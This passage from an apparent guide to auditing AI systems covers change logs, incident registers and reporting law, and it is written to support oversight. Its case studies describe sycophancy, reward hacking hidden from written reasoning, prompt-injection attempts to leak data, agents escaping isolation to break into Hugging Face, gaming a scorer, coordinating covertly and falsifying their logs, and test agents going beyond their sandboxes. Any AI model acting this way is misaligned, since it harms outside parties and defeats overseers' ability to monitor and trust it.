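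Whoop sells a fitness band with a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each day, and described the feature as a wellness tool that was not for diagnosis. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, rejected that limit in a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). Whoop had advertised "medical-grade" insights, the display showed readings on a colour-coded gauge with a target range, and some customers were using the feature to monitor their high blood pressure. The FDA found that the disclaimers did not outweigh this evidence. It was concerned that a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needed treatment.

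SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that Whoop changed the product and its labelling, and that the FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 to give companies more latitude to offer blood pressure readings purely for wellness. The FDA then dropped its enforcement, but only for the modified version. An auditor who relied on that decision would have to confirm that they were examining that version.

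Whoop trained its model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings. It maintains that the FDA never questioned the feature's accuracy. But accuracy could differ between people who buy fitness bands and people with high blood pressure. Once there was evidence that the second group relied on the feature, an auditor had good reason to ask how many of them were in the validation data.

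Narrow limits on intended use can be justified. A developer that writes "adults only" tells hospitals that its evidence covers only adults, which they need to know. If auditors tested every excluded use, developers would write vaguer statements to avoid the tests, and small vendors could not afford the extra testing.

A sensible compromise is to let the developer set the limits on intended use but require it to give auditors evidence of what happens outside them. The developer should therefore also provide usage data and its own analysis of foreseeable misuse. The usage data should show who uses the system and for what, and include blocked attempts, support tickets and any exceptions granted to particular customers. The misuse analysis should include the uses the developer considered and decided not to guard against.

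Suppose 8% of the files sent to the scan reader don't list an age, and the software accepts them. The auditor checks a sample of these files against hospital records and finds that half are from children. About 4% of real use then falls outside the stated limit. The auditor can test the tool on children, or report the 4% next to the 97% so that hospitals see both. If the developer had made the software reject files without an age, the auditor could reasonably leave children out of the tests.

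Usage data is often personal, so the auditor may have to work from totals or from samples with names removed. A vendor whose software runs on a hospital's own computers may not hold the data, in which case the hospital must supply it. People rarely tell a chatbot why they are asking, so any breakdown of its uses involves guesswork. The developer should therefore explain how it sorted the conversations. A new product has no usage data, so the auditor has only the misuse analysis to go on. The developer has an incentive to keep that analysis short, so the auditor should list likely misuses before reading it.

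## Change logs

Readers of an audit need to know when its conclusions stop applying, because developers often change a product and keep its name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An auditor who tested "GPT-4o" in June 2024 could not assume that people were using the same model the following spring.

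A change log is a dated record of every change to a model or system that could alter its behaviour or risk. A good one lets the auditor work out which findings still hold.

### What can change under the same name

| Component | A change that keeps the name | A finding it could undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) | The developer compresses the model to run it more cheaply | "It solves 80% of these problems" |
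| Later training | A further round of training rewards answers that users like | "It corrects users' mistakes" |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation) | A new line tells the model to be brief | "Its medical answers include warnings" |
| Filters | The filter stops only the most suspicious requests | "It blocks requests for cyberattacks" |
| Routing between models | A smaller model answers some questions at busy times | Any result from tests of the larger model |
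| Tools | The chatbot gains the ability to run code | "It can describe an attack but not carry one out" |
| Memory | The chatbot starts to recall earlier conversations | "Private details stay in one conversation" |
| Monitoring thresholds | Staff get an alert after ten suspicious requests instead of three | "Staff notice misuse within a day" |

Even a sensible edit to a system prompt can affect test results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a line that Anthropic added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt in September 2024. The line told the model not to describe news from after its training cutoff as unverified, and only to tell the user when the cutoff was. A test of how the model handles false news stories might give different results before and after that edit, although the weights were the same.

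Configuration drift, the difference between the settings an auditor tested and those now running, can result from dozens of approved changes or from a single unrecorded change.

A model's lineage consists of the earlier model it started from, the datasets and training runs that shaped it, and any other models that generated its training data. If a developer finds a flaw in one model, lineage records show which later models may have inherited it. The change log overlaps with these records, but an auditor reads the log to find out what happened to one product rather than where its model came from.

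### Release notes and internal logs

Release notes, which announce changes to customers, are usually short and leave out whatever the developer considers minor. An internal log should also cover changes that staff later reversed, trials on a few users, and the training behind each version. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) argued that outside audits would depend on records of this kind, and pointed out that other industries had clear standards for which records to keep, while AI mostly had none.

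Suppose an auditor confirmed in February that a chatbot refuses at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. By June the internal log has four new entries:

| Field | Filter | Prompt | Routing | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | C-118 | C-131 | C-140 | C-152 |
| Date | 3 March | 9 April | 12 May | 2 June |
| Component and change | Cyber filter blocks at a risk score of 0.7, up from 0.5 | System prompt has a new line about subscription prices | Smaller model answers some requests | Model can run code and open web pages |
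| Reason | Filter was blocking security professionals | Users kept asking | Shorter waiting times | Customer demand |
| Approver | Product manager | Safety lead | Head of infrastructure | Safety committee |
| Tests rerun | Wrongly blocked requests only | Full refusal test, no change | Speed only | Refusal test, without the tool |
| Share affected | All users | All users | 5% of requests | 20% of users |
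| How to reverse it | Restore old score, minutes | Delete the line, minutes | Switch off routing, minutes | Disable the tool, an hour |

The auditor should first ask whether the February tests still measure the claim. If they don't, the auditor has to reopen the audit. If they do, but the results might now be different, the auditor can rerun the affected tests. Otherwise, the developer only needs to notify the auditor.

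The chatbot needs further auditing because of its new tool. In February the auditor tested whether the chatbot would explain an attack. Rerunning those questions would not show whether it would use the tool to carry one out, perhaps after reading hidden instructions on a web page.

The filter change needs a partial retest, using the same requests with the new setting. The auditor should also ask why a product manager could weaken a safety filter on their own. If company policy requires the safety team's approval, the entry shows a breach of that policy regardless of the retest results.

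The routing change could make the developer's claim false even though it affects only 5% of requests. If the larger model refuses 99.5% of cyberattack requests and the smaller one only 80%, the overall refusal rate is 0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 98.5%, which is lower than claimed. An attacker could also keep trying until the smaller model answers. The auditor should therefore run the February tests on the smaller model.

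The developer only needs to notify the auditor about the line on prices, since it reran the full refusal test and found no change. The auditor should still read the exact wording, because staff can label almost any change "pricing".

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

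The update combined several changes, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A log that listed each improvement beside its own good test result would have been accurate but would not have revealed the problem. When a developer combines changes, the log needs an entry for the combination, with results from testing the changes together.

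When OpenAI tested the combined update, its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. A useful log entry would record the scores, the testers' doubts and the company's reason for overriding those doubts.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested ChatGPT on Saturday, early on Monday and again on Wednesday would have used three different systems, all called GPT-4o. Customers had little chance of knowing this, because OpenAI had not proactively announced the update, expecting its effect to be subtle. OpenAI also admitted that its release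 notes contained too little about the changes. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### A penalty in the wrong place

A log that begins at release would miss mistakes made in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Auditors often look for signs of it in a model's reasoning.

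In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

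In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty was the cause, although one comparison is limited evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar result. The affected run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

If a developer had released such a model, an auditor with only a release log would have seen a new version whose reasoning mentioned cheating far less often, and might reasonably have reported an improvement. The auditor therefore needs to know whether any training run in the model's lineage rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. For each run, the log should state which reward signals the developer used, which parts of the output each signal covered, and which later models came from the run. Developers may discover a mistake like Google's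 months later, so the log should also give the date of discovery.

### A change that skipped review

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI had also blamed an unapproved prompt change for an incident that February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

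If staff log a change only when someone approves it, unapproved changes never appear in the log. The developer needs software that automatically records the running prompt whenever it changes, so that anyone can compare this record with the list of approvals.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its editing history. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages and, as the headline of Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) records, gave itself a new name. xAI's investigation blamed an update to other code, which had brought back a set of discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

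The programmer Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's behavior was missing from the published prompt history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating it. An auditor who relied on that copy would have missed the line. It is safer to log the complete text the model receives, including everything the surrounding code adds.

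xAI was still more open than some of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that Google DeepMind and Meta had published no system prompts for their leading systems.

### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

A log can be incomplete, so the auditor should also check for changes independently. A secure hash can confirm that a model's files haven't changed, but not that the public servers are running those files. To check that, the auditor can compare the public system's behavior with that of the model in the hashed files.

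One way to detect a change to a model is to repeatedly ask it a question with several equally good answers. Suppose an auditor asks the audited model 1,000 times to pick a number from one to ten, and it picks seven 600 times. A month later, the auditor asks the public product the same question 1,000 times, and it picks seven 520 times. The gap is 8 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such gaps vary by chance, is √(0.56 × 0.44 × 2/1,000), or about 2.2 points. A gap of at least 3.6 standard errors, like this one, would occur only about three times in 10,000 if nothing had changed.

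An auditor who ran this check weekly and investigated every result with less than a 5% probability would get two or three false alarms a year from an unchanged system. A stricter cut-off, such as 0.1%, avoids most of them but makes small changes harder to detect.

A mismatch between answers shows that something changed, but the cause might be as harmless as a new date in the system prompt. A match is less informative, because the answer to a question about numbers could stay the same even after the developer loosens a cyber filter. The auditor should therefore include questions closely related to the audited claim. The auditor should also keep the questions secret and send them from ordinary accounts, since a dishonest developer could otherwise route those questions to the audited model.

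Trials on a few users are hard to catch this way. If a developer gives 1% of accounts a trial version, an auditor with ten accounts has only about a 10% chance of having one in the trial. For trials this small, the auditor has to rely on the log's record of what share of users was affected.

### When a conclusion expires

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and to define what counts as a material change. If a condition no longer holds, the auditor would flag or downgrade the conclusion until someone has reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation company whose activities no longer fit its certificate must apply to amend it.

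For the chatbot, the auditor might write: "Valid until 31 August for this model version, with the cyber filter set to block at 0.5 or lower and no tool for running code." The March filter change would then have suspended the conclusion at once, without argument over whether the change mattered. Developers can help draft such conditions. The Gemini 4 Argon report, for instance, has a separate section for the key assumptions behind Google's assessment of loss-of-control risks.

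The expiry date is a backstop for changes that nobody anticipated. To choose it, the auditor has to consider how fast the thing they examined usually changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest:

- a deep review once or twice a year for slow-moving matters, such as governance, safety culture and security;
- a review after each major event, such as a training run, a release or an incident;
- continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, such as settings, the model's behaviour and how people use it.

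A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which was in use for about five days. Automated monitoring could have caught it, but only if someone had thought to measure sycophancy.

Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors are large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, and warn them against overreacting to small changes. Until the field agrees on thresholds, the contract can set one for each claim. For example, the chatbot's auditor might agree to retest if the refusal rate in the developer's weekly test falls by half a percentage point.

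### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the developer's initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Springlex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation* reproduces part of the definition.

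CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the test to the example of a retailer's hiring tool. The vendor's assessment covers ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and some members supported or contributed to the series the paper belongs to.

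It finds other changes harder to classify:

- using the tool for every job the retailer advertises;
- retraining it regularly on the latest twelve months of applications;
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off score through the vendor's own settings page;
- replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

Whether a change requires a new assessment depends largely on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. A vendor that describes its planned changes broadly can therefore make more changes later without being reassessed. As of June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment.

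An auditor should ask for the list of planned changes, but should decide what to retest by checking whether each change could make the vendor's claim false. For example, if the vendor claims that selection rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points, a lower cut-off score could widen the gap beyond that, even if the vendor had planned for the change and the law requires no new assessment.

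The legal test also applies to one system at a time. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a program that scores patients' risk before surgery. A second vendor's program uses those scores to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm program now receives scores unlike those in its validation tests, and may miss patients who are getting worse. The alarm program's change log would be empty because that program hasn't changed. The hospital therefore needs a log that covers both programs and records which one feeds the other.

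CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare changes with. A chatbot's auditor has to create that baseline by recording its exact configuration at the time of the audit.

A vendor that relies on the exemption for systems already on sale will also need the log to show that it has not changed the design significantly since the high-risk rules began to apply.

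### Frequent changes and the cost of keeping up

Developers object that they change large products too often for anyone to log and re-audit every change. They are right about re-auditing, and waiting for an auditor could even be harmful, as OpenAI's late-night prompt edit shows. Urgent fixes should come first, followed by the log entry and any retest.

The objection is much weaker against logging. Version-control tools already record who changed which line of code and when, and a developer can track prompts, filters and training settings the same way. Most of the extra work is recording the reasons for changes and rerunning tests. A small vendor could limit full entries to the components named in the audit's conditions and keep automatic records of the rest. The developer would also need these records to investigate an incident.

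Auditors can check a random sample of entries instead of reading them all. Suppose a developer marks 1,000 changes in three months as needing only notice. If the auditor checks 60 at random and agrees with the developer every time, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the developer misjudged fewer than 5% of the 1,000. That could still be nearly 50 changes, so it makes sense to check a larger share of the changes that affect filters or training. Small changes can also add up, as they did in GPT-4o, which is a reason to rerun the main tests at fixed intervals even when no single change would justify it.

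The company under audit cannot control some changes. If a hospital's reception chatbot runs on another firm's model, the hospital's log may be empty for a week in which that firm replaced the model. The hospital can ask for a fixed, dated version and for notice before the firm withdraws it. If the firm refuses, the auditor should set a very early expiry date for any conclusion about the chatbot.

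## Incident histories

An incident history is a record of harms, near misses and failed safeguards, with their causes and corrections. Auditors read it alongside the change log, because a filter that engineers loosened in March may explain a run of complaints in April.

### What counts as an incident

Ezell and colleagues take their definitions of "incident" and "hazard" from the OECD. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be damage to people's health, property, communities or the environment, a violation of rights, or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

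A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if not for luck or a late catch. The OECD's definition of a hazard is wide enough to include near misses, but a register should list them separately from other hazards because a near miss has already happened. A reported flaw is a weakness that someone has told the developer about, whether or not it has affected anyone.

| Term | Example from the fracture-detection software |
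|---|---|
| Incident | The software misses a fracture, the doctor sends the patient home, and the bone sets badly |
| Near miss | The software misses a fracture, but a second doctor spots it before the patient leaves |
| Hazard | The software accepts files that don't list an age, so a child's scan could get through |
| Reported flaw | A researcher tells the developer that the software fails on rotated images |

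Suppose the developer learns that its software missed 42 fractures in a year, resulting in two incidents in which patients were injured and 40 near misses. If the register includes only incidents, the auditor sees two events that look like bad luck. If it also includes near misses, the auditor might notice that 30 of the 42 X-rays were taken on the same model of machine.

Two figures for OpenAI from 2026 show how much the reporting threshold can matter. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because they may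 cover different periods and kinds of event. But an auditor who received only the published reports could miss most of the incidents the company knew about.

The developer should give auditors its incident register, its written definition of an incident, and some examples of events that staff judged to fall just short of that definition.

### What a register entry contains

Suppose a travel company's booking agent reads a hotel web page with hidden instructions and tries to send a customer's card details to a stranger. A network rule blocks the message. The developer's entry might look like this:

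| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier and class | I-57, near miss |
| Dates | Happened 6 May; staff noticed 9 May; corrected 14 May |
| What happened | Agent tried to send card details to an unknown address; nothing left the network |
| How staff found out | An engineer was reviewing blocked traffic |
| Exact version | Model, system prompt, filters and tools running on 6 May |
| Severity, with reason | High, because only one safeguard was left |
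| Causes | No filter on web pages; hidden text on the hotel's page; model treated the text as the customer's request |
| Correction | New filter for web pages |
| Evidence that it worked | Staff replayed the same page and 200 variations; the filter stopped all of them |
| People told | Safety lead, 9 May; hotel, 10 May |
| Related entries | I-31, a similar attempt in February |

The three causes in the example correspond to the three types that Ezell and colleagues distinguish. System factors come from design and training. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act, though the term doesn't imply that agents think as people do. A developer that looks for all three types is less likely to stop at blaming the hotel's page. It can't remove hidden text from other people's websites, but it can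 filter what its agent reads.

The auditor also needs the records behind the entry, which Ezell and colleagues put into three groups:

- activity logs, which record what went into and came out of each component, including prompts, web pages, the model's written reasoning and its actions;
- system documentation, including exact versions, change logs and the settings needed to rerun the event;
- information about tools, such as which ones the agent used, how it got access to them, what they returned and any errors.

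One proposal is for developers to put only the less sensitive information in an incident report and keep the rest for investigators who ask. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why investigators need the rest. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe it but don't explain why the model complied. To find out why, and to judge whether the fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and documentation of the defences before and after the fix.

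Developers often delete logs after a short time. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. An auditor who arrives in October could therefore find that the logs for a May entry have been deleted. To prevent this, the developer should stop deleting the relevant logs as soon as staff open an entry. Keeping all logs for years would be expensive and bad for users' privacy, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

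### Why counts need a measure of use

An increase in recorded incidents doesn't necessarily mean that a system has become more dangerous. Here are two quarters for an imaginary chatbot:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 12 | 18 |
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million |
| Incidents found per million conversations | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Share of conversations monitored | 50% | 25% |
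| Incidents found per million monitored conversations | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The chatbot's recorded incidents rose by half from one quarter to the next, but use tripled, so the incident rate seems to have halved. However, the developer also halved the share of conversations it monitored. If monitoring found all the recorded incidents and the developer chose the monitored conversations at random, the true rate probably stayed about the same.

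The developer should provide figures on how much the system was used, and how much of that use was monitored, along with the incident register. Conversations are a reasonable unit of use for a chatbot, but hours or actions may suit an agent that runs overnight. If customers judge developers by raw incident counts, developers have a reason to look less hard for incidents.

### What developers must report by law

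| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
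| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | The same harms; the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police |
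| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly the same as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The duties for high-risk systems will have little effect until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027. Signatories to the Code of Practice are already expected to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve a serious incident, then a final report within 60 days. An auditor should ask for all the updates as well as the final report, because together they show how the developer's explanation changed.

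The deadlines also start at different moments. A developer that takes three weeks to determine that an incident occurred could still meet a 72-hour deadline that starts at the determination. The auditor therefore needs the date of the first alert as well as the date of the determination.

Many events that matter to an auditor fall below these thresholds. None of the fracture software's 40 near misses would count as a serious incident under the AI Act, though together they could disprove the developer's claim about accuracy. A filter may also fail thousands of times without harming anyone. SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, and it is unclear whether the EU Code covered it, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

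An auditor should ask for copies of all reports to regulators and a list of events that staff considered reporting but didn't, with their reasons.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and of an internal research model. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation from each other and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

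In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signals:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were communicating through the store. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
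- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the store unavailable. The next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.
- Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

If each of these events had been entered in a near-miss register, someone reading the entries together would have seen agents misuse the same software store repeatedly over six weeks. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the communication between agents was. Axios reported on these signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

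The pattern is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. A large research operation may get many alerts that lead nowhere, and an auditor would need to know how many before criticising the decision of 27 June. The messages that on-call staff exchanged that day would also help. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company's report for containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from either its models or its employees.

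OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An auditor could test that claim by running the preserved logs through the monitor.

### What METR received and what it could establish

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail what the three outside investigators received. Two came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, and their evidence improved each time. The transcripts in the table record individual agents' reasoning and actions.

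| Visit | Records | What the researchers learned about them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; all the entries from the main message board, late on the last day | They could not tell how complete the records were, so they drew no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time and answers about how OpenAI had chosen them | The transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity |
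| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search, some of which they already had | The agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board |

The researchers measured completeness by picking messages at random from the board and trying to trace them to the agents that wrote them. During the second visit, they traced only three of 15 messages about the attack, though OpenAI later traced three more. With the final set of transcripts, they traced 99 of 100 random messages. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have based their account on a small selection that OpenAI had made.

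They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free credit to run GPT-5.6 Sol on the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

Wijk and colleagues used these records to establish that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly a search for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task.

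On the third visit, the researchers found that some of the evidence was false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had made the record show a command or result that differed from what had happened. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler cases. Auditors who rely on an agent's logs should therefore ask whether the agent could change them.

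Other questions remained open for several reasons:

- **The model was unavailable.** OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so nobody could test how it would behave in slightly different conditions.
- **The scope was narrow.** It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's response.
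- **The records had gaps.** Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and none gave times for individual actions. The researchers had to estimate the times from clues, and OpenAI supplied 20 exact ones as a check.
- **The researchers depended on AI to read the records.** They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. In one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The researchers could not exclude the possibility that it misled them deliberately.

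OpenAI also used its right to redact the published report. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* disagreed about the investigation's value. One argued that the work was not independent because future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the researchers return twice when the first records proved inadequate. The findings about what the agents did seem well supported, because the researchers tested whether the records were complete and published the limitations. But they did not examine whether OpenAI has fixed the cause, so their report is not evidence that it has.

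### Do tests and partners' incidents belong in the history?

In a 4 August post, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more cases, both in tests that outside organisations ran on its models with reduced safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute asked agents to attack a simulated network. It gave them internet access to download tools, but did not explicitly say what else they could use it for. It later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the simulation, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model registered accounts with outside companies and reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed. The institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

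The other case occurred at Irregular, a security testing firm. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July.

Test results belong in the test records, and developers have a good argument for leaving them out of an incident history. Testers try to make models fail, so the developers that tested most thoroughly would list the most incidents. An auditor would also struggle to find real incidents among thousands of successful attacks by the developer's own staff.

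However, a test can cause harm or reveal a failure it was not designed to look for. A sensible rule would be to enter a test event in the incident history if it affected people or systems outside the test, or if a safeguard meant to contain the test failed. Irregular's case and the Hugging Face break-in both qualify on both grounds, and the alert of 27 June qualifies as a near miss. A harmful answer to a tester who is trying to get one does not qualify on its own.

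METR would also like companies to record such behaviour more consistently. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigations.

A developer and its partner should both record an incident that happens at the partner, even if the partner made the mistake. Irregular is responsible for its configuration error, but OpenAI's other customers may want to know that the model will attack a real website if it mistakes the site for a practice target. Using the same identifier in both histories would keep an auditor from counting the incident twice. The developer may not have the logs, so its contracts should specify how quickly partners report incidents and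 how long they keep records. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on notification.

### Legal reasons to write less down

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

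Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. According to Boone, the attorney general cited the company's report that agents used internally could disable monitoring, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the attorney general as calling the break-in one of "80 known incidents" of loss of control. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that a shorter incident register is safer.

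California also objects to what OpenAI did not disclose. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The case shows why a developer might worry about how others will use a frank account of its failures, but it does not show that staying silent protects a company.

The same worry can affect outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI has meanwhile begun to encourage internal reporting with a new process for raising safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

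Other industries have ways to reduce the deterrent. One is legal privilege, which keeps certain material out of court. Since 2005, US law has largely protected the analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, but not patients' original records. An equivalent for AI could protect a developer's analysis of why an incident happened while leaving the logs available to courts. However, companies might label ordinary records as analysis to protect them.

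Existing legal privilege may not keep incident reports confidential. Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers to gain this protection, but in 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway for business reasons. A company that shows an auditor its lawyers' confidential advice will also usually lose the privilege for that advice. Material prepared for litigation can remain protected, and a US appeals court ruled in 2010 that Dow Chemical had not lost protection for such material by showing it to its auditor, Deloitte.

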